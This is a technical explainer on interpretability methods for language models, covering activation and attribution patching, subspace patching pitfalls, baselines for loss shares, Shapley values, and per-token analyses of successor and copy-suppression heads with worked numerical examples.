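Patching replaces a component's output with the value it takes on one chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher chooses a *clean* input, such as "The Colosseum is in", and a *corrupted* one that differs in some respect, such as "The Louvre is in". They run the model on one input and save the component's output, then insert the saved value while running the model on the other.

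Inserting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is needed. If the model stops answering "Rome", the component was needed. This is counterfactual ablation, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. The reverse, denoising, inserts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to bring "Rome" back.

When the replacement output comes from a second input, the experiment can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Changing the Colosseum to the Louvre in the prompt locates components that handle the landmark. Changing the English prompt to "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates components that handle the language, but may miss those that recall the city, because both prompts require the same fact. Using the component's average output over many texts gives less control, because the landmark, the language and everything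 else change at once.

The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose component C raises the probability of a German word and depends on two earlier components, A and B. In an AND arrangement, C is active only if both A and B signal that the text is German. In an OR arrangement, C is active if either one does.

| Arrangement | Corrupt A alone in a clean run | Restore A alone in a corrupted run |
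|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | C stops working | No change, since B is still corrupted |
| C needs A or B | No change, since B is still clean | C works again |

Corrupting one input at a time in a clean run reveals both inputs to an AND but neither input to an OR. Restoring one input at a time in a corrupted run does the reverse. The loss gap comes from ablating a component in an otherwise normal run, so it also misses the inputs to an OR.

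The order of testing can also affect the result. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search that restores components one at a time and drops any that seem to make no difference. In an AND, where the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, so the search drops A from the circuit but leaves it restored. Restoring B then recovers the output, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept only A.

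A component can pass a restoring test even if it relies on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize", but the saved output comes from a run in which the head was working normally, so it already includes the effect of the head.

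### The difficulty of finding pairs

Paired inputs work best if they match token by token. Li and Janson illustrate this with "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so patching inserts the value for "a" at "city" and the value for "city" at "in". Much of the resulting damage comes from this misalignment rather than from the negation.

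Pairing German sentences with their English translations has the same problem, because the two languages differ in word order and number of tokens. The indirect-object prompts avoid it only because researchers wrote them from templates. Li and Janson argue that studies of ordinary text will need replacements that work at any position. In their circuit experiments, they used one optimal constant per component for almost the whole prompt.

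Researchers can also create the corrupted input automatically by adding random noise to the clean input's token embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this is now rarely done, partly because the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. The model could still recover the correct answer with slightly less noise than the original study used.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching requires a separate run for every component. The graph that Li and Janson use for GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and each would need its own run if the researcher wanted to test them all. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the calculation that shows how a small change in each activation would affect the loss. The estimate is

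$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_{c} L \cdot (r - c)$$

where c is the component's current output, r is the replacement and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The formula assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from c to r.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct token's logit exceeds the other's by a neuron's activation, which is 3. The loss is 0.05 nats, and its gradient is small because the model already assigns the correct token a high probability. If the activation is replaced with 0, attribution patching predicts that the loss will rise by 0.14 nats. It actually rises by 0.64 nats, because the loss climbs faster as that probability falls.

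The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects were weakly related to measured effects (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) identified two situations in which the estimate misses important components. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change barely moves that weight, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head. And if a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either can make the component look unimportant.

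The quality of the estimate also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on models that control robots. For one model, the estimates had no significant correlation with the measured effects (r = 0.09).

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They add the next term of the approximation, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes along the way:

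$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_{c} L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = r - c$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the component's output. Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a warning score. In the two-token example, the second term is 0.20 nats and the score is 1.4, so the correction is larger than the original estimate. The corrected estimate is 0.35 nats, only about half the true value. Splitting the change into three equal steps and recalculating both terms at each step gives 0.61 nats.

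Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every component's effect by attribution patching, then correcting the estimates only for components with high scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82 percent. Their method better estimates the effect of the replacement the researcher has chosen, but it cannot fix a poor choice.

### A direction the model does not normally use

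A researcher can also patch a single direction in a component's activation space and leave the rest of its output alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and c_A and c_B are the component's activations on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

$$c_B + (v \cdot c_A - v \cdot c_B)\, v$$

Researchers often find the direction v by training it to change the model's output as much as possible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction found this way can control the output even though the model does not normally use that direction.

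They give an example with a tiny network that outputs the number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and it computes

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit passes the number on. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

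If a researcher patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch worked by moving part of the difference in the first unit into the second, although the result makes the direction seem to carry the input. Patching both units in full would have changed them from (1, 0) to (5, 0) and left the output at 1.

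The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured how much this reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong one. Patching the whole MLP block in layer 8 increased the lead by 8 percent, but patching one trained direction inside the block reduced it by 46.7 percent. They then removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the block's output, which should make no difference if the model uses the direction. The reduction fell to 13.5 percent, so most of the original effect had come from combining the removed part with a dormant one.

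A trained direction in the residual stream did much better on the same check. Patching it reduced the lead by 140.7 percent, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5 percent after the corresponding part was removed. Patching a single direction is therefore not always misleading, but a large effect is not enough to show that the model uses that direction.

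Researchers disagree about how to interpret the MLP result. The two parts might both belong to the model's normal computation and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it implausible, because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every MLP block between two components that communicate. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway reading.

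Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general explanation that does not depend on settling this. They prove that if a researcher splits a component's activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign. In the tiny network, patching the first two units in full has an effect of 0, which is the sum of +4 from the trained direction and −4 from the direction perpendicular to it.

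They also found that the training objective causes most of the excess. An objective that keeps rewarding larger effects favours directions whose effects the rest of the activation would normally offset. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A researcher who trains a "German direction" should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole component it came from.

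### Patching moves a contrast, ablation removes a level

The results of patching and ablation can differ even when both work exactly as intended. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows this in a simplified model where each component adds its own contribution to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. Let component i contribute a_i(x) on input x. Patching it from input A into input B changes the score on B by

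$$a_i(A) - a_i(B)$$

while ablating it, which here means deleting its contribution, changes the score by

$$-a_i(B)$$

The effect of patching depends on how much the component's output differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its output on just one of them. Either effect can be large while the other is small.

Suppose the sign of a score determines the model's answer, and the score is the sum of two components' outputs. Each component contributes −0.5 on input B and 1 on input A, so the score is −1 on B and 2 on A. Patching either component from A into B raises the score on B to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one by setting its output to zero raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though nothing in the network has compensated for the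 ablation.

The opposite can happen to a neuron with an activation of 10 on German and 9 on English. Zero ablation could do a lot of damage because it changes the German activation by 10, while replacing it with the English mean changes it by only 1 and does little. In this simplified model, replacing the activation with any value r changes the score in proportion to r minus the current activation, so this disagreement between patching and ablation also comes from their different choices of r.

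Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching the output of the first MLP block flipped the answer in 85 percent of pairs. After Khemais edited the weights to remove the directions involved, the model still answered 57 percent of the relevant inputs correctly.

The theory assumes that contributions add up and that the decision is a linear function of their sum. Khemais says the theorems do not establish that real networks meet these conditions, and the experiments cover only small transformers on synthetic tasks. In a real layer, ablating an attention head also changes the input to the MLP block after it. Over 39 ablations, the theory's predictions tended to get worse as this interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83). Based on the first 14 ablations, Khemais had claimed that a range of interaction sizes separated good predictions from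 bad ones, but withdrew the claim when the separation failed on all 39.

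## What share of the performance does a rise in loss represent?

Ablating a component gives a loss gap in nats, but people usually want to know what share of the model's performance depends on that component. The share varies greatly with the choice of denominator.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats on German text, and ablating one attention head raises it by 1.0 nats. The rise is 50 percent of the intact model's loss. If a simple baseline predictor has a loss of 6.0 nats on the same text, the model improves on it by 4.0 nats. Ablating the head removes 1.0 of those 4.0 nats, or 25 percent of the improvement.

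Quirke and colleagues reported that ablating their German neuron raised the loss by over 10 percent, which is the increase divided by the intact model's loss. That figure needs no baseline, but it isn't a share of performance, because it compares the damage with the errors the model was already making. As a model improves, its loss shrinks and the same increase becomes a larger percentage. Part of the loss would also remain for a perfect predictor, since even that could not always tell which word a writer will choose next.

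### Choosing a baseline

The share of the improvement over a baseline is

$$\text{share}(c, D) = \frac{\Delta(c, D)}{L_{\text{base}}(D) - L(M, D)}$$

where Δ is the loss gap and L_base is the baseline's loss on the same data category. The simplest baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every token the same probability. Its loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, whatever the text. For the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, a uniform guess costs 10.83 nats.

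A token-frequency baseline gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context. An n-gram model also uses the few tokens before the one it predicts. For example, a 3-gram model counts how often each token follows each pair of tokens. In the table, the intact loss is 2.0 nats and the gap is 1.0, as before. The losses of the last two baselines are invented.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Model's improvement | Head's share |
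|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 10.83 nats | 8.83 nats | 11% |
| Token frequencies | 6.0 nats | 4.0 nats | 25% |
| 3-gram model | 3.5 nats | 1.5 nats | 67% |

If the baseline is a uniform guess, the denominator includes everything the model has learned, even that "the" is a common word. A 3-gram baseline already accounts for word frequencies and short word sequences, so the denominator includes only the model's improvement beyond those. The share exceeds 100 percent when the ablated model does worse than the baseline.

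The essay *Dmitry's Koan* (January 2025) shows that a weak baseline can mislead. It compares a large Llama model with a transformer with random weights, which predicts about as well as a uniform guess. According to the essay, n-grams of up to three or four tokens account for almost all of the difference in loss. A personal computer can build such an n-gram model by counting, yet its loss is higher than GPT-1's (2018). An explanation can therefore account for most of the improvement in loss over a random model and still leave out nearly everything that makes a large model useful.

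"Almost all" depends on starting from random weights. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated how the lowest achievable loss falls as a predictor sees more of the preceding text. If H_n is the lowest achievable loss with n preceding tokens, and H_∞ is the limit with unlimited context, then approximately

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

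They estimated γ at 0.325 for a set of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. By this formula, increasing the context from one token to the three that a 4-gram model uses closes only 25 to 30 percent of the remaining distance to the limit. So n-grams look nearly sufficient if the baseline is a uniform guess, but far from sufficient if it is a predictor that already sees the previous token.

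The researcher must also decide which text to fit the baseline on. The probabilities of a token-frequency model fitted on German already reflect that the text is German, whereas a model fitted mostly on English gives German words very low probabilities. If switching to the English-fitted model raised the baseline loss on German from 6.0 to 9.0 nats, the head's share would fall from 25 to 14 percent. A paper that reports a share should therefore also give the raw losses, so that readers can apply a different baseline.

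### The "loss recovered" score

Many papers report the part of the improvement that survives an intervention instead of the part that disappears. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used such a score in *Causal scrubbing* (2022) to grade explanations of how a model does a task. An explanation specifies which activations matter and which properties of the input they depend on. Researchers then replace activations with their values on other inputs, choosing only replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The score is

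$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements. The same formula works for an ablation. In the German example, the loss recovered is (6.0 − 3.0) / (6.0 − 2.0), or 75 percent, and the head's share is the other 25 percent.

Redwood's baseline is the loss when the model's predictions are shuffled, so that each one is scored against the answer to some other input. This baseline is worse than an uninformed guess, because confident wrong predictions have a high loss. For example, a classifier that always gives 99 percent probability to the correct one of two equally common labels has a loss of 0.01 nats, and shuffling raises that to 2.31. A predictor that gives each label 50 percent regardless of the input has a loss of 0.69 nats, so it "recovers" 70 percent of the loss.

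Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, including its confident ones. It warned that the score can be negative or exceed 100 percent and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". The score is mainly useful for comparing explanations of the same behaviour.

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders use the same formula with a different baseline. Their score measures how well the model works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations at a layer. In the usual procedure, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes, researchers run the model with its original activations, then with the reconstruction, and then with zeros at that layer to get the baseline. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included this score in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders.

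Zeroing the whole residual stream at one layer removes everything the model has computed up to that point, so the baseline loss is very high and even a poor autoencoder can score well. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10 percent as much compute.

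A high score also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders in which part of the network stayed frozen at random values. They were only modestly worse than fully trained ones at preserving the model's loss. A version whose random directions could shift slightly during training did about as well as a standard autoencoder, and sometimes better. Karvonen and colleagues likewise consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient.

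### Converting loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, the amount of compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the altered one. A researcher uses a curve of loss against training compute to find this amount, then divides it by the compute used to train the intact model.

If loss follows a power law, L = αC^(−β), where C is compute and α and β are constants fitted to the data, the fraction of compute is

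$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{intact}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β were 0.1, for example, raising the loss from 2.0 to 2.1 nats would make the model equivalent to one trained with 61 percent of the compute. The same rise is only 2.5 percent of the model's improvement over a baseline with a loss of 6.0 nats. Raising the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 nats would make the model equivalent to one trained with 1.7 percent of the compute.

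The two scales differ so much because later improvements take far more compute than early ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 nats takes much less compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. With β at 0.1, reaching a loss of 9 takes about 3 times the total compute needed to reach 10, while reaching 2 takes about 58 times the total needed to reach 3.

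Models also learn the simplest patterns first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested EleutherAI's Pythia models throughout training on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. The loss on this text fell early in training, then rose as the models learned more complex patterns. Later the loss fell again because the models learned to infer the text's statistics from the context.

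Bushnaq and colleagues provide enough data to compare the two scales on a real model. They took a 67-million-parameter transformer, split the weights of its attention and MLP layers into about 10,000 small active parts, and estimated how important each part was at each token. Then they measured the loss with various parts removed. The third column of the table is calculated from their losses and the uniform-guess baseline of 10.83 nats.

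| Parts kept | Loss | Improvement over uniform guess kept | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 nats | 100% | 100% |
| All parts, without a small remainder | 2.72 nats | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others ablated by random amounts | 2.84 nats | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance score above 0.5 | 3.02 nats | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The last version keeps 96 percent of the improvement but performs like a model 8 percent of the way through its training. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would have a very different impression of the decomposition from one who saw only the second.

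The compute figure also depends on the curve. Bushnaq and colleagues used the loss of their own model at earlier points in its training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the loss drop further. A partly trained model therefore tends to do worse than one that completed a shorter run with the same compute, so a curve made from partly trained models tends to give a higher percentage. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that comparing percentages between models assumes that developers trained the models with similar efficiency. If the last half of a model's training barely lowered its loss, even a tiny gap in loss will correspond to half the compute.

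A researcher studying one category of data needs a separate curve for that category. Shilov and colleagues did this for a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. During training, they steered what the model learned from biology articles into a few designated neurons and attention heads. They then set those neurons and heads to zero and compared the resulting losses with curves fitted to four normally trained models of different sizes.

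| Test articles | Compute penalty after ablation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and the environment | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% |

A penalty of 99 percent means that a normally trained model could match the ablated model's biology loss with 1 percent of the full compute. Part of this penalty came from the unusual training, since the model already had a penalty of 85 percent before ablation. Ablation therefore reduced the equivalent compute from 15 percent to 1 percent. Shilov and colleagues adjusted each token's logit by a fitted constant before measuring the loss, so that the loss would not look high merely because the ablated model gives biology words extremely low probabilities.

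Equivalent compute is only another way to express a loss, and two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. A penalty of 38 percent also does not mean that a model trained without the component would need 38 percent more or less compute to reach a given loss.

### Why shares do not add up

Even with a fixed denominator, the shares of separate components may not add up to 100 percent. If removing components A and B together raises the loss by 1.0 nats, each component's share of that combined effect is the rise in loss from removing it alone, divided by 1.0 nats.

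If A and B are backups for each other, removing either one raises the loss by only 0.1 nats, because the other can largely replace it. Each has a share of 10 percent, and the two shares total 20 percent. If A instead detects that the text is German and B uses that signal to predict German words, neither helps without the other. Removing A, B or both raises the loss by 1.0 nats, so each has a share of 100 percent and the two shares total 200 percent.

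A list of single-component gaps can therefore understate or overstate what the components do together. In real networks, one reason the gaps can add up to too little is self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage from removing an earlier one. Whether a backup takes over can also depend on what replaces the removed component's output. *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model trained with random parts switched off. The model normally uses components M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2's output to zero activates M3 and does little harm. Replacing it with M2's output on another input does more harm, because M2 still appears to be working and M3 stays inactive.

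Some combinations of components that each seem unimportant can also do serious damage when removed together. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition so that any combination of the parts it rates as unimportant could be removed with little effect, then searched for combinations whose removal had a large effect. The divergence between the altered and original models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. They do not think a good decomposition has to withstand every combination, but the result shows that the effects of separate removals may reveal little about the effect of a joint removal.

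### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players in a game, gives shares that always add up. Applied to ablation, it removes the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the extra loss that each component's removal causes. For a set N of n components, component i receives

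$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)\big]$$

where g(S) is the loss gap with every component in S ablated, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the probability that S contains exactly the components removed before i in a random order. With two components, there are only two orders, so A's value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(A) + g(A,B) - g(B)\big]$$

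This is ½(0.1 + 1.0 − 0.1) = 0.5 nats for the backups and ½(1.0 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 0.5 nats for the chain. B also receives 0.5 nats in both cases, so the values add up to the joint gap of 1.0. The Shapley value is the only rule whose values always add up to the joint gap and that also treats interchangeable components equally, gives nothing to a component whose removal never changes the loss, and produces the same result whether researchers average the gaps or the values over several data categories.

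But the equal values don't show how the two arrangements differ. Disabling the model's German requires removing both of the backups, but only one of the links in the chain. This difference appears in the interaction, which is the joint gap minus the sum of the single gaps.

| Arrangement | Gap without A | Gap without B | Gap without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
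| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backups | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Shapley values also depend on how the researcher divides up the network. If B is an MLP block, the researcher might split it into two groups of neurons that are both necessary. The chain then has three components that share the nat equally, so A's value falls from 0.50 to 0.33 nats even though the model hasn't changed.

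An exact calculation needs the loss for every possible subset of components. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, and therefore about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets. Researchers can instead sample random removal orders and average the results, but this still takes a lot of compute. If two of the 156 components form the chain described above, removing A raises the loss by 1.0 nats when A comes before B and doesn't change it when A comes after. Estimating A's value with a standard error of 0.01 nats then takes 2,500 random orders. Each order needs two runs over the test text, one just before A's removal and one just after, so A alone takes 5,000 runs. Going through each of these orders in full to get the values of all 156 components takes about 390,000 runs. Fitting a regression to many random ablations can take fewer runs, but it requires assumptions about how the effects combine.

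A Shapley value can also understate a component's role in normal operation, however many orders are sampled. On average, half of the other components are already missing when a given component is removed, so much of its Shapley value comes from networks that barely work. A component that matters a lot in the intact model may make little difference in those networks.

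## Which examples does a component help, and which does it harm?

Researchers can look for the data that a given component matters to, instead of the components that matter to a given category of data. To do this, they ablate the component while the model processes a large and varied sample of text, and calculate $d_i$, the change in loss at each token $i$.

A positive $d_i$ means the component was helping the model predict token i, and a negative $d_i$ means it was making that prediction worse. The researchers sort the tokens by $d_i$, read the highest and lowest ones in context, and look for something they have in common. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compared per-token losses in this way, one attention head at a time.

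Once the researchers have a rule that picks out a category K, they can calculate how much of the component's help falls in it:

$$\text{share of help}(K) = \frac{\sum_{i \in K,\; d_i > 0} d_i}{\sum_{d_i > 0} d_i}$$

The share of a component's help that falls on one kind of data is different from the share of the model's performance on that data that depends on the component. For example, 90 percent of a head's help might fall on German text, even though removing the head raises the loss on German by only 0.01 nats.

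### A head that continues sequences

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "14" into "15". They first found these heads from the weights alone, by calculating which logits a head would raise if it attended only to a single token, for each token in ordered sequences such as numbers, days, months and letters. The best head in Pythia 1.4B was L12H0 (layer 12, head 0, counting from zero).

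To see what this head does on ordinary text, they drew 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, or about 65,000 predictions. They measured the head's direct effect by replacing its output with its average over the sample. They then used fixed rules to sort the cases where the ablation raised the loss.

| Behaviour | Rule for the correct next token |
|---|---|
| Successorship | It directly follows, in an ordered sequence, one of the five tokens the head attends to most |
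| Greater-than | It is not a direct successor, but comes later in a sequence than one of those five tokens |
| Acronym | It is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the token the head attends to most |
| Copying | It has already appeared in the passage and is one of the five most attended tokens |

Successorship accounted for 38.2 percent of the reduced loss, the other three behaviours for about a third, and the remaining 28.7 percent fit none of the rules. The head also helps the model predict acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Gould and colleagues had reason to expect successorship before they looked at any text, but nothing in their weight calculation suggested that the head would help with acronyms.

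The shares depend on which of the head's effects the ablation removes. Successorship's share of the reduced loss fell to 27 percent when Gould and colleagues removed the total effect, and to 6.5 percent when they removed only the indirect effect. The name "successor head" therefore mainly describes what L12H0 contributes directly to the output.

Gould and colleagues also tested whether the model needs this head to continue sequences, since it might not even if many of the helped tokens continue one. They collected 64 passages in which the next token continued a numbered list. In all 64, ablating L12H0 lowered the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head did, again counting only direct effects. A head can therefore be the main contributor to one kind of prediction even when that kind makes up well under half of what the head does.

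### A head that lowers the probability of repeated words

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to L10H7, a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that this head consistently pushed the model away from the correct answer, so it was unclear why training had produced it.

McDougall and colleagues found the explanation by studying ordinary text, where L10H7 performs what they call *copy suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

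They ranked predictions on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, by how much ablating the head raised the loss. The top 5 percent carried half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They took a sample from that 5 percent and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

1. Before the head acted, a token from the context was already among the model's ten most likely predictions. They measured this by applying the model's final step to the residual stream at that depth.
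2. That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
3. It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80 percent met all three conditions. This result describes only the 5 percent of predictions where the head helps most, which account for half of its helpful effect. The other half is spread over the remaining 95 percent.

### Keeping only the proposed mechanism

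McDougall and colleagues tested the explanation on all the text with an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept the head's contributions from only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. In the example, the head can do little except attend to "love" and lower its logit.

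Like Li and Janson, they measured how far this changed the model's predictions using the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token v, $q_v$ is the probability after the intervention, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The change in loss at a position is $\ln(p_y/q_y)$, where y is the true next token. The KL divergence averages this log ratio over every possible next token, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. It is therefore the expected rise in loss if the text had been sampled from the intact model.

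The score compares the average divergence when only the mechanism remains with the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is gone:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

The result was 76.9 percent. In the 1 percent of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1 percent.

The procedure can preserve much of a head's effect even if the head does something else, so these scores need to be compared with those of other heads. When McDougall and colleagues applied the procedure to the other heads in the last three layers, L10H7 scored highest, but many others also scored above 50 percent. A stricter version, which recalculated L10H7's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, preserved just 25 percent of the effect. Allowing for related word forms and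 fitting an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary raised that to 61 percent. The evidence that L10H7 suppresses copies is strong, but the account of what determines where it attends is incomplete.

### Why the same test gives 77, 82 and 45 percent

McDougall and colleagues also calculated the score from the loss on the true tokens. Copy suppression explained 82 percent of the head's effect on average loss, but only 45 percent when they ignored whether each token's loss rose or fell. An invented example with four tokens shows how the two percentages can differ.

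| Token | Change in loss, head ablated | Change in loss, mechanism kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Sum | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Sum, ignoring signs | 1.30 | 0.65 |

The mechanism explains 83 percent of the effect (1 − 0.05/0.30) by the first sum and 50 percent by the second. The simplified head makes errors on every token, but some are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel in the average.

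The KL divergence cannot cancel in this way because it is never negative. It still gives a higher score than the absolute change in loss, partly because, when changes in the logits are small, it grows roughly with their square. If the simplified head left half of every logit change unexplained, the absolute change in loss would be about half as large as under full ablation, but the divergence would be about a quarter as large. The scores would then be about 50 and 75 percent, not far from the actual results.

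McDougall and colleagues point to another cause. If an ablation lowers the true next token's probability from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, the loss at that token rises by 0.69 nats, but the divergence can be as low as 0.0004 because the token is very unlikely either way. The simplified head keeps only its effect on strongly predicted tokens, so it misses many changes of this kind.

The 82 percent figure is the right one for explaining why the head is useful to the model on average, but the 45 percent figure is more informative for predicting how the head will affect the loss at a particular token.

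### How help and harm cancel

Attention head L10H7 lowers GPT-2 small's average loss, yet it harms almost as many predictions as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers show the same pattern to a lesser extent, making the prediction worse on more than a quarter of tokens. McDougall and colleagues found two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, that harm the majority of predictions but still reduce the average loss, because they lower the loss by more when they help than they raise it when they harm.

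A well-adjusted component can still harm individual tokens. Suppose that only two words can come next in a certain kind of sentence, and that one of them, which appeared earlier, comes next 40 percent of the time. Without the head, the model gives the earlier word a probability of 60 percent. The head lowers this to the correct 40 percent and raises the other word's probability to 60 percent.

| True next word | Share of cases | Change in loss when the head is ablated |
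|---|---|---|
| The earlier word | 40% | −0.41 nats |
| The other word | 60% | +0.41 nats |
| Average | | +0.08 nats |

The head makes the model perfectly calibrated but still harms 40 percent of the predictions. The average loss gap is only a fifth of the typical change in loss at a token, so a component can strongly affect every prediction in the category even when the gap is small.

The choice of category can make the same head look entirely harmful. If a researcher selects only tokens that repeat an earlier word, the gap in this example is −0.41 nats. These are exactly the cases where copying was correct, but that information isn't available to the model when it predicts the token. This explains the earlier results on L10H7. In the indirect-object task, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so a head that suppresses copying always works against the right answer.

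A researcher who reports a loss gap should also give the share of tokens with a negative change and the average absolute change. If the category rule uses the true next token, they should also measure the gap on similar contexts that continue differently.

### When removing heads improves performance

If a component hurts a model overall on some category of data, ablating it should improve the model on that category. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. Removing a few heads from SmolLM3 raised its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 70.4 to 83.5 percent without further training.

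SmolLM3 has 576 attention heads. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed each one in turn and measured accuracy on 2,000 problems. They took the ten heads whose removal raised accuracy most and tried removing all 175 possible sets of one, two or three of them. They then tested the best set, without changing it, on 1,000 other problems.

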